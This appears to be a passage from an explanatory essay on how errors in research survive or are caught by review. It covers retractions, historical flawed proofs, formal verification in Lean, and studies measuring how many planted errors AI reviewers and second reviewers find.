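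Editors did not necessarily ignore the warnings, either. These were first-round reviews, so the authors could respond before publication. For 28 papers, a referee suggested a fix, and the editor may have believed that the revision solved the problem. A referee's warning can even make fraud harder to see, if it leads authors to replace a suspicious image with a more convincing one. Editors can better guard against this by asking for the original image files instead of a better figure.

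The 37% also doesn't measure how often referees notice serious flaws, because a paper rejected on a referee's warning never enters a study of retractions. Suppose that referees report the flaw in 60 of 100 badly flawed papers, that editors reject 36 of those 60, and that journals publish the other 64 papers and later retract them all. A researcher would then find warnings for 24 of the 64 retracted papers, or 37.5%, although the referees caught 60% of the flawed papers. The researcher would get the same figure if referees caught 37.5% and editors ignored every warning. The similarity between the rate per review, 26%, and the 30% of planted major errors that *BMJ* reviewers found means little.

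Referees raised the relevant problem in about a third of reviews when the paper was later retracted over its data, methods or results, but in about a tenth when it was retracted for plagiarism or duplicate publication. A referee can question a method from the manuscript alone, but must know the original or search for it to recognise copied text. Referees whose other reviews covered similar topics were also more likely to raise the problem, as were those with a longer reviewing history.

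### How many retractions, how late, and who starts them

Zheng and colleagues cite Retraction Watch counts of 29 retracted research articles in 2000 and nearly 3,000 in 2021. Researchers interviewed in Retraction Watch's *Which kind of peer review is best for catching fraud?* (2018) compared retractions to arrests, which can rise because there is more crime or because the police are more active. The increase therefore does not show that referees now miss a hundred times as much. Similarly, a journal with no retractions may have published sound papers or may be unwilling to deal with bad ones.

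The time from publication to retraction varies widely. Journals retracted the Surgisphere papers within weeks because their results had stopped trials around the world. *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* reports that in 2020 a journal took 57 days to retract a study of how well masks block the coronavirus. A
 paper on a trial of the drug favipiravir for Covid-19 was retracted after five and a half months. These papers had unusually attentive readers. Carlisle wrote that false studies often come to light years after publication, and that more years can pass before a journal retracts them. After publishing the zombie trial, *Anaesthesia* asked the authors' institution to investigate and was still waiting more than a year later.

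According to retraction notices, the first concern often comes from someone outside the journal, but the notices vary in how much they explain. *Retraction Note* (Dabbous, El‑Sayed and colleagues, 2021) records that people raised concerns about the favipiravir paper after publication and the editors asked for the raw data. The authors sent several versions of the dataset, but none fully reproduced the published comparison of patients' backgrounds. Of 46 Covid-19 retractions in *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research*, 15 gave no clear reason, so it would be hard to use the notices to count reliably who prompts retractions.

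A reader's complaint also led to the retraction, in September 2026, of a systematic review, a paper that gathers and summarises earlier studies (Khalpey, Rorvig and colleagues, 2026, *Retraction*). The review claimed to include 21 studies, but the journal found that it cited no source for seven of them and described them as "internal, unnamed, or representative studies". Two more entries named authors who were missing from the reference list. Anyone who tried to look up all 21 studies would have noticed these problems without needing hidden data. The authors accepted these facts but wanted to correct the paper instead of retracting it.

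### Errors that never lead to a retraction

Errors don't lead to retractions if nobody finds them, or if an editor leaves them uncorrected or fixes them with a short notice. The researchers interviewed by Retraction Watch said retracted papers are a small and unknown fraction of those with serious problems. We therefore can't use retractions to calculate how often later readers catch an error that the first reviewers missed.

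Retractions also mix fraud with honest mistakes. Zheng and colleagues cite two earlier studies that attributed about two-thirds of retractions to misconduct. The error in the mask study, by contrast, was a misunderstanding of the test's limit of detection, the smallest amount of virus it could reliably measure. A referee who knew the test could have raised the problem after reading a description of the method. But someone who invents patients can make the summary table look normal, and even a careful referee may be unable to tell without the raw data. Fraud is probably much rarer among all flawed papers than among retracted ones, so retractions are likely to exaggerate how often a second reader needs the raw data.

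## Published proofs that turned out to be wrong

Apart from any computer calculations, the whole argument of a mathematical proof is on the page, and mathematicians nearly always agree that a step is invalid once someone points to it. So lack of access, which was the reason with the invented patients, usually can't explain why an error in a proof survives review. The important question is what the person who found the error did that earlier readers had not.

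### Two colour swaps that fail together

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood showed that one step fails.

Kempe used the fact that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He took such a region out, coloured the rest of the map, and put it back. If its neighbours used three colours or fewer, the fourth was free. If they used all four, he tried to free one by swapping colours.

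The proof handles the case of four neighbours correctly. Suppose they are red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around the empty region. The regions that can be reached from the red neighbour by crossing only red and blue regions form what is now called a Kempe chain. Swapping red and blue throughout the chain causes no clash, because every coloured region bordering it is green or yellow. If the chain does not include the blue neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour blue and frees red for the empty region. If it does, the chain and the empty region form a closed ring that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. The green–yellow chain from the green neighbour cannot cross that ring, so swapping its colours frees green.

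With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. In the hard case of Kempe's proof, the neighbours are coloured blue, red, yellow, green and red, in that order. One chain links the blue neighbour to the yellow one, and another links the blue neighbour to the green one.

1. The blue–yellow chain walls off the first red neighbour from the green one. Swapping red and green in the chain that starts at this red neighbour turns it green.
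2. The blue–green chain walls off the second red neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping red and yellow in the chain that starts there turns it yellow.
3. No neighbour is red any more, so the empty region can be red.

Either swap works on its own. But the wall in step 2 is partly made of green regions, and step 1 can turn some of them red. The wall then has a hole, so the argument for step 2 no longer holds. If you make both swaps using the original chains, two regions that share a border can both end up red.

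Heawood drew a map on which this happens. Charles de la Vallée-Poussin reached the same conclusion in 1896 with an example of only 15 regions. A reader who checks each swap against the original colouring will find nothing wrong. To see the error, the reader has to make both swaps on a map, or ask whether the fact used in step 2 is still true after step 1. Heawood refuted Kempe's argument but not the theorem, which mathematicians proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. He also used the sound part of Kempe's work to prove that five colours are always enough.

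### The lemma that seminar groups missed

The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky described two errors in his own papers in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. The first was in a paper he wrote in 1992–93 on motivic cohomology, which applies ideas from the study of shapes to the solutions of equations. The paper let him and his colleagues avoid relying on a lemma (a smaller result used in a larger proof) by Spencer Bloch. Andrei Suslin had found a mistake in Bloch's proof soon after it was published in 1986, and the eventual repair replaced one paragraph with thirty pages.

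From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied Voevodsky's paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing a mistake. In 1999–2000 he gave a series of lectures on the subject while Pierre Deligne, a colleague at the Institute for Advanced Study, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma itself could not be repaired. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for every application, and published the corrected argument in 2006. The Institute's *Publications* page for Voevodsky now carries a warning about the lemma, which is also in the version that Princeton University Press printed in 2000.

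The seminar groups had the same text as Deligne and were presumably skilled readers. Voevodsky thought the mistake had survived because a technical argument is "hardly ever checked in detail" when it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments known to be correct. Those two features give every reader the same sensible reasons to skip a step, so several seminars may have been little more likely to catch the mistake than one.

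### A counterexample that did not settle the matter

Voevodsky's other error was in a result that he and Mikhail Kapranov announced in 1990 and published in full in 1991. They claimed that algebraic structures called strict ∞-groupoids could describe all homotopy types, which record the features of a space that survive bending and stretching. In a strict structure the rules of combination hold exactly, whereas in a weak one they hold only up to corrections that the structure tracks.

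In 1998 Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, showed that this cannot be true, because strict structures fail even for an ordinary sphere. At the centre of his argument is a short, well-known calculation. Some elements of a strict structure can be combined in two ways, written here as ∘ and •, which obey the rule

(a ∘ b) • (c ∘ d) = (a • c) ∘ (b • d)

There is also an element *e* that changes nothing when combined with another in either way. Inserting *e* gives

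a • b = (a ∘ e) • (e ∘ b) = (a • e) ∘ (e • b) = a ∘ b

a • b = (e ∘ a) • (b ∘ e) = (e • b) ∘ (a • e) = b ∘ a

So the two ways of combining are the same, and order makes no difference. On a sphere, however, changing the order has an effect that topologists can measure. A weak structure can represent that effect as a correction, but a strict one cannot.

Simpson noted that other mathematicians had known for some time that strict structures are inadequate. He wrote his version to cover a wide class of constructions, including the one Kapranov and Voevodsky had used. But he could not say where their proof went wrong. Their paper gave few details, and Simpson had to prove one proposition that they had left to the reader.

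Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky believed this until the autumn of 2013. Other mathematicians stopped using the result, but he recalled that nobody challenged the two of them on it. He said this was because Simpson had not located the mistake, so it could have been in either paper, and because he and Kapranov both had strong reputations by then.

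Mathematicians took years to locate the error. *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* (2005) recounts Simpson's conclusion that one of the two papers must contain an error, without saying which. According to *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017), most people by then seemed to accept that Simpson was right, but the location of the mistake was still unclear. In *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020), Hadzihasanovic traced it to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4, which some mathematicians had already suspected. The sentence states that a certain sequence of elementary transformations must exist, but Hadzihasanovic gave an example where none does. He also proved a version of the first half of the original argument, so the fatal mistake was confined to the second half.

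It took seven years for someone to refute the published theorem, another 15 for one of its authors to accept the refutation, and seven more for someone to identify the faulty sentence with confidence. Simpson's calculation takes only two lines, but a reader who accepts it must distrust the entire paper without knowing which part is wrong. Checking a single identified sentence in Lemma 3.4 is much easier.

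Nautilus, a science magazine, counted two errors in about 60 papers by Voevodsky. That includes only the errors people found. One came to light because Deligne, a leading mathematician, happened to check a lecture course line by line, and few papers are checked that closely.

### The twelve referees of the Kepler conjecture

Referees can find a deep error before publication by questioning the author closely. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026) recounts that several mathematicians then began an intensive check, and that two months later a question from one of them exposed a critical gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it, partly with help from his former student Richard Taylor, and published the proof in May 1995.

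That kind of checking did not succeed with the Kepler conjecture. Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998 that had about 300 pages of text and relied on many computer calculations.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. In 2003, after years of work, the panel reported that it was 99% certain the proof was sound but could not verify all the calculations. Hales later wrote that the referees had become exhausted and quit. The journal published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared elsewhere in 2006, nearly eight years after he submitted it. The editors also adopted a policy that referees might not check the computer part of such proofs line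 by line.

The referees were 99% certain of the proof, but that figure gave readers no way to find any errors that might remain. In January 2003 Hales had announced a different kind of check, the Flyspeck project, which would produce a formal proof. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* explains that in a formal proof every logical inference has been checked back to the axioms of mathematics, however obvious it looks.

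That paper also reports that an argument in the published proof was incomplete. The team noticed the gap while preparing the "blueprint", a reorganised version of the text for the formal proof to follow, and corrected it with a small revision. It was found by people rather than a computer, before the formal proof was finished. Twelve referees had worked on the same text for years, but the team writing the blueprint had to turn each passage into something a computer could check, so they had less freedom to accept a step because it looked plausible.

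The Flyspeck team finished the project in 2014, having checked both the text and the calculations. The formal proof follows the original in outline but divides space in a modified way suggested by the mathematician Christian Marchal. It therefore establishes that the Kepler conjecture is true, but does not verify every page that the referees read.

### What a proof assistant makes a checker do

After his experience with Deligne, Voevodsky also turned to computers. In *Univalent Foundations*, the 2014 talk behind his essay, he predicted that proof assistants, programs that check proofs written in a precise formal language, would eventually become the norm. Lean is a widely used example. To check Kempe's proof in Lean, someone would have to write it in Lean's formal language.

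1. Define every term, including what a map, a border, a colouring and a chain are.
2. State the theorem using those definitions.
3. Break the argument into small steps and, for each one, name the earlier results it uses and show that their conditions are met. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that does the final checking, tests each inference against fixed rules.
4. Prove everything that the original calls obvious or leaves to the reader. Lean lets the user mark a missing proof with the word "sorry", but it keeps track of every theorem that depends on one.
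5. Ask Lean to list the axioms that the finished theorem rests on, which exposes any assumption slipped in along the way.

Kempe's error would stop the work at the third of these. Before making the second swap, the user has to show that the blue–green wall still stands in the current colouring. Kempe showed only that it stood in the original colouring, which Lean treats as a different object. The user would have to prove that the first swap leaves the wall intact, and would fail because the swap sometimes breaks it.

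A referee can write "the proof is correct" after checking every line or only three, and an editor can't tell which from the report. The editor doesn't need to trust whoever wrote a Lean proof, because anyone can rerun the check. This is a new review of the argument, independent of the referees' reports. For logical errors in the argument it covers, a completed formalisation should have a conditional catch rate close to 100%.

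In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) describe a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, and they note that such languages demand far finer reasoning than people normally write. They also warn that translation software may repair a flawed proof, so that Lean accepts the result and nobody learns that the original was wrong. Their own system has to avoid this because students need to see their mistakes. A journal that wants to correct a published paper also needs to see the mistake.

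### Errors that formalisers and readers have found since

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort since 2024 to formalise a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof depends on a lot of earlier mathematics, which also has to be formalised. While working on some of this, Antoine Chambert-Loir of Université Paris Cité found an error in a lemma about divided powers, an algebraic construction that later theories build on. *New Scientist* reported the error in December 2024 under the headline *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof*. The repair was quick because specialists knew of another argument in the later literature, and the theories still hold.

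This is more reassuring about the theorems than about the checking. Mathematicians had relied on the result for decades, and experts could fix the proof once they knew it was wrong. But they had little reason to reread it, since the theory worked. Chambert-Loir had a reason because he was formalising the result in Lean, where a citation cannot replace a proof.

People still find errors simply by reading. In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published a claimed proof that P is not equal to NP, which would settle the most famous open question in computer science. The paper argued that any method for SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be met, must take exponential time. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, answered that the argument falls far short of a proof because it makes an unwarranted assumption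 about all possible SAT algorithms. They asked for the paper's withdrawal and an investigation into how it had passed peer review. The paper's authors published a reply defending it.

Here two specialists found the problem without a formal proof, by asking whether the assumption was justified. In Lean, the authors would have had to prove the assumption or see it listed among their axioms.

In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Until then, formalisation had mostly been too slow to serve as a routine check. Flyspeck took more than a decade, and Buzzard's project was expected to take years. Buzzard told Anthropic that such techniques would help find and remove errors in the existing literature and reduce referees' workload.

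Buzzard explained in *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it*, a post on his Xena blog, that the formal proof follows a 1995 account of the argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, not the modern route his team is taking. So it does not verify everything his project would have checked.

### When one AI agent passes a false lemma

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes a log of the run, in which dozens of Claude agents wrote statements to be proved. Other agents usually checked whether each statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and these checks caught several false ones.

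On the last day, a reviewing agent passed a lemma that was false as written. Another agent then worked out a specific case and found a counterexample. The reviewer admitted that it had argued about that case instead of computing it. That evening, an agent objected to a different lemma that a reviewer had passed. The reviewer rechecked its reasoning and saw that it had cancelled a multiplication from both sides of an equation in a setting where different points can have the same multiple. It had approved the step as "true on its own".

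In the log, an agent also made the same kind of slip in its own work less than three hours earlier, and noticed it. All the agents ran on the same model, so they may well have been prone to the same mistakes, but a second agent still caught some that the first had passed. The log does not show how often this worked, because the excerpts were chosen, mostly by Claude, for being interesting.

If both agents had missed a false lemma, Lean would still have rejected every attempted proof of it. The mistake would have wasted time but would not have made the final theorem less reliable. Ordinary peer review has no comparable check after the second reader, and neither does the grading of a proof by an AI model when the proof is written in everyday mathematical language.

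The team checked the proof further after its platform showed "Proved", because the platform had checked each theorem separately and assumed the statements it relied on were true. Two theorems that depended on each other could both have passed. The team rebuilt all 29,511 theorems from source and confirmed that there were no circular dependencies and no extra axioms. Two separate checking programs also examined the proof. Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days*.

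### Does the formal statement mean what it should?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. Suppose someone formalises the four-colour theorem and defines a colouring as any assignment of four colours to regions, forgetting to require that neighbouring regions get different colours. Lean would then accept a proof that assigns red to every region, because each step is valid, even though the resulting theorem would be worthless.

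A subtler version of this is a theorem whose conditions nothing can satisfy. For example, any statement about all maps with both fewer than three regions and more than five is true, because no such maps exist. In the Fermat log, Claude considers whether one of its lemmas is true for this reason in some cases.

The job left for the human reader can be very small. People wrote none of the Lean in the Fermat project apart from the one-line statement of the theorem:

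for all whole numbers *n* > 2 and all positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n*

Anyone who knows what a power is can check this line. Without the word "positive", it would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Anthropic also used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics. A reader who accepts this line does not have to read the other 13 million lines.

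Checking a formal statement takes more work when it depends on more definitions. To check a formal version of Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem, a reader would have to go through the definitions of strict ∞-groupoids, homotopy types and what it means for one to describe the other. An error in one of those definitions could be as hard to see as the one in Lemma 3.4.

### Three checks on one refutation

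The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely used conjecture about 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three yes-or-no variables. Trying every combination of *n* variables takes about 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm also needs exponential time on the hardest cases, at least about 2^(δ*n*) steps for some fixed δ > 0. Researchers had published many proofs that other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true. Those proofs are still valid, but they no longer give a reason to believe that those problems are hard.

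In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time, as Aaronson (2026) described it on his blog, grows roughly like

exp(*n* ÷ √log *n*)

Because √log *n* grows with *n*, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n*. For any δ > 0, the algorithm therefore takes fewer than 2^(δ*n*) steps once *n* is large enough.

Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), on the blog *Computational Complexity*, that the refutation came with a proof checked in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. One of Anthropic's internal Claude models had found the core algorithm for a second refutation on 16 October, before OpenAI announced its result. Anthropic published this refutation as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026).

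These checks cover different kinds of error. The Lean proof rules out a faulty step like Kempe's or the one in Lemma 3.4, but it doesn't establish that the formal statement is the right one. Checking that takes more care here than with Fermat, because the statement has to define what an algorithm is and what counts as a step. If the definition allowed too much computation in one step, a fast algorithm would mean little. Anthropic's refutation helps here because a mistake in the wording of OpenAI's formal statement would not carry over to a separate argument. The researchers who wrote the simpler proofs had seen the result, so their work was less independent, but a short proof lets many more people check the reasoning.

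Simpson had no such help in 1998, so anyone who doubted him could suppose that the mistake was his. If a researcher now presented an old proof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, people would know which side to believe without first having to find the mistake in the proof.

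## AI reviewers as the second reader

Most scientific papers rest on data and judgement as well as logic, so nobody can check them in Lean. But an AI model can read a paper in ordinary language, as a referee does, and if it hasn't seen the referees' reports, its own report is a fresh review. How much that review adds depends on whether the model finds errors that the referees, or another model, missed.

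### Mistakes in papers that had passed review

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 published AI papers: 1,600 from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from the journal TMLR. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty proof steps and totals that did not add up. A second copy audited the list and removed entries it classified as false alarms.

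The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of papers. More than half were in the mathematics. Most were minor, but one ICLR paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. The checker called a mistake potentially substantive if it could change a result or confuse a typical reader. It flagged at least one of these in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers.

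The average number of flags per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Longer files could explain some of the increase at NeurIPS, which began requiring authors to put their appendices in the main file in 2024. But the count also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper.

To see how many flags were right, the researchers themselves checked 316 of them in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. All 60 papers had at least one flag for a substantive mistake, so the checker may be more or less accurate on other papers. To see how many mistakes it missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written. Over three runs, the checker found an average of 60%. Together these figures suggest that a published paper contains about

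4.66 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.4 mistakes

and that the checker finds 3.9 of them. If that is right, its conditional catch rate for mistakes that survived peer review is 60%.

The true rate for errors that matter is probably lower. Referees had already had a chance to remove the obvious errors from the published papers, but nobody had screened the planted ones. Referees may also have noticed some of the small mistakes without bothering to report them, and mistakes such as wrong equation numbers are easy to find if you look for them.

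### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, built a much harder test from papers accepted at ICML 2025. They had GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out each paper's main claims and rewrite passages so that a claim no longer held. A second copy of the same model then rejected errors that seemed too easy to spot. A third copy, told that someone had broken one of the paper's claims, tried to find the error, and the researchers discarded every error it found. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's survived both checks. The benchmark has 713 papers with one error each.

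Five models then read the papers as PDFs and listed up to ten suspect passages, most important first. GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error in 39.1% of papers, but it ranked the error first in only 9%. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 listed the error in 35.2% of papers, and the other three models in between 20% and 23%.

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. A reviewer got credit only if its review mentioned the error as a weakness. Their system, also called ProReviewer, is a small model that keeps a log of claims, questions and notes as it reads, then cites log entries in its review. It found 27% of the errors. Six other systems found 2% to 21%, although three of them ran on a model about 50 times larger.

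Some of the errors missing from ProReviewer's reviews were in its log, so an auditor who read the log could have recovered them without finding them in the paper. But an auditor who checked the reviews only against the log would have passed nearly all the faulty points. When two people checked 120 points from the reviews, the log supported 98% of them, but only 84% rested on log entries that also described the paper correctly.

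Newer models have done much better in other tests. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. They tested several models inside OpenAIReview, an open-source program that has a model read a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the errors this way, compared with 59.8% when it read the whole paper in response to one prompt. It caught 85% of the errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47% of small changes to the mathematics.

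In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found his first set too easily, so he revised it several times and began deleting important information as well as changing it. GPT-5.5 still caught 71 of the final 100, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, and the weakest of the eleven systems caught 30.

The most detailed benchmark is in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), who planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as contradictions, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Twelve systems reviewed the papers, including the researchers' own, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies, checks calculations with code and looks up cited papers.

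| Test | What reviewers had to find | Best system | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | One error in each of 713 papers | GPT-5 | 39% |
| Fang and colleagues | One error in each of 115 papers | ProReviewer | 27% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Errors in 24 papers from eight fields | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | 72% |
| Litvak | 100 errors in 10 psychology papers | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers | Skepthical | 71% |
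| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 errors in 15 machine learning papers | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81% |

Better models explain only part of the gap between 27% and 81%. Xi and colleagues kept only errors that a leading model had failed to find, while Zubeldia and colleagues included some typos and some contradictions between a paper's abstract and its body. Xi and colleagues also allowed ten guesses per paper, whereas GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 on each.

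AI reviewers also find many more errors when given detailed instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a one-sentence request for a referee report, it found 12% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions, it found 37%. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, went from 29% to 61%, and it wrote programs to check the papers' numbers only when it had the detailed instructions. Boudreau's review of experiments on human referees found no comparable effect.

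Downloading the cited papers also made a difference in astrophysics, where Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors and no other system found more than 27%. Skepthical had to download the papers, while Claude Code could have but never did. In machine learning, where the models' built-in knowledge of the literature seems better, looking up the papers gave Skepthical no advantage.

None of these rates shows how AI reviewers compare with people, because no human referees read the same altered papers. The *BMJ* reviewers found about 30% of major planted errors, but those were different errors. AI models also wrote most of the errors in the tests of AI reviewers, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that AI reviewers may notice such errors more easily than the ones experts worry about.

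### How much a second model adds

Litvak calls the models "surprisingly uncorrelated" in the errors they catch. GPT-5.5 missed 29 of the 100 errors in his test, and the other systems caught 22 of those 29 (76%), leaving seven that no system caught. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 missed 28.4% of the errors and six models together missed 16.7%, so the other five caught 41% of the errors GPT-5.5 missed.

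Those are the rates for a whole group of second readers. For a single second reader, the rate depends on how good the reader is and how closely its catches match the first reader's. Suppose two reviewers each find a share *p* of the errors, and the correlation between their catches is *r*. The chance that both find a given error is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). Subtracting this from *p* gives the share that only the second reviewer finds, which is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). The first reviewer misses a share 1 − *p*, so

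conditional catch rate = *p*(1 − *r*)

If the reviewers are independent, *r* is 0 and the second catches its usual share. If *r* is 1, it catches nothing new.

Zubeldia and colleagues report a correlation of 0.27 between the errors found by Skepthical and those found by Claude Code with detailed instructions. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors and Claude Code found 61.0%. The version of the formula for reviewers with unequal detection rates implies that Skepthical found about 55% of the errors Claude Code missed, that Claude Code found about 41% of those Skepthical missed, and that together they found about 83% of all the errors.

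The *FLAWS* benchmark also gives something close to a conditional catch rate, because it contains only errors that a model wrote and then failed to find.

| Second reader | Share found of GPT-5's misses | Share found of Gemini 2.5 Pro's misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 28.3% | 39.3% |
| Grok 4 | 19.2% | 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.6% | 23.4% |

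Strangely, GPT-5 caught more of its own misses than any other model did. This may be partly an artefact of the scoring. On the first pass, the researchers gave credit only if the wording of a model's answer closely matched the altered text. On the second, an AI judge could also give credit, so some of GPT-5's "misses" may be errors it had found the first time. Litvak ran models three times on the same papers and found that the repeats caught nothing extra.

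The models rank in the same order in both columns. In this test, at least, a second reader's skill mattered more than whether it came from a different company. A weak model may have unusual blind spots and still be a poor choice, because it rarely finds anything.

### Why models that err together can still help each other

Other studies seem to contradict Litvak. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

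The same thing happens when models act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 items out of 1,000, where independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, their combined vote is worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges like these would hardly help, since the total can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, or about 2.6.

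However, the correlations in these studies are fairly similar to those between AI reviewers. In astrophysics, Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 for pairs of reviewing systems. At a correlation of 0.39, a second reviewer would still catch 61% as many of the first reviewer's misses as an independent reviewer would.

Litvak's models aren't really uncorrelated either. If all eleven systems had worked independently and every error had been equally hard, there would have been about a 1.5% chance that at least one error would get past all of them, but seven did. Under the same assumptions, 0.7% of the errors would have got past all six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, but 16.7% did. Models therefore miss many of the same errors, but a second model often catches enough of the others to be worth having.

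Whether several models help also depends on how their answers are combined. On the questions about Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time. But a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model (90.5%). When one model is right and the others all make the same mistake, the majority vote is wrong. Reviewers of a paper don't have to vote. If only one of them reports a faulty equation, an editor can still check it.

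A vote among AI models can do better than the best single model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 versions of AI judges checked labels on products sold online. Their votes were worth only about 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel did better than every individual judge. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. By the formula for equally good reviewers, a second judge from another family would catch about 40% more of the first judge's misses than one from the same family.

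Even two versions of one model can make different errors. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same model, changing only the random starting point of the training. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

All seven errors that Litvak's systems missed were omissions. For example, he had deleted from one paper the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader should wonder whether they tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked, but no system flagged this. The AI judges of clinical notes also had trouble with missing facts. Adding more models of this kind may not help if none of them checks for what a paper should contain.

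### False alarms

An editor who pools several AI reviews gets the false alarms from all of them. Litvak's eleven systems produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates. Reading them all would have revealed about two more planted errors per paper than using GPT-5.5 alone. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong.

Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false alarms by having each system review copies of the papers without planted errors. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of each system's flags were clearly false, except for two small open-weight models. In machine learning, the figure was between 11.5% and 22.7% for single models with detailed instructions. Skepthical had low rates on both sets, at 2.8% and 4.0%. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these flags were clearly false in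 astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

These figures may be too low, since the researchers counted doubtful flags separately from false ones. AI models also made most of the decisions about which flags were false, and nobody checked those decisions against a human's. The researchers did check the AI panel's decisions about planted errors for one paper, and the human annotator agreed in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the panel had credited a catch that the annotator rejected.

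Finding more errors can mean raising more false alarms. When GPT-5.5 received a shorter list of things to check in the astrophysics papers, it found 69% of the errors instead of 61%, but the share of its flags that were clearly false rose from 3% to 17%. The shorter list might suit an editor with time to check every flag better than an author with a deadline.

Asking authors which comments were wrong is an imperfect way to count false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview on a public website, where users disliked 283 comments. An AI judge classified 109 of these as false alarms and 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so the votes are weak evidence about the rest.

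### Adding an AI reviewer to human ones

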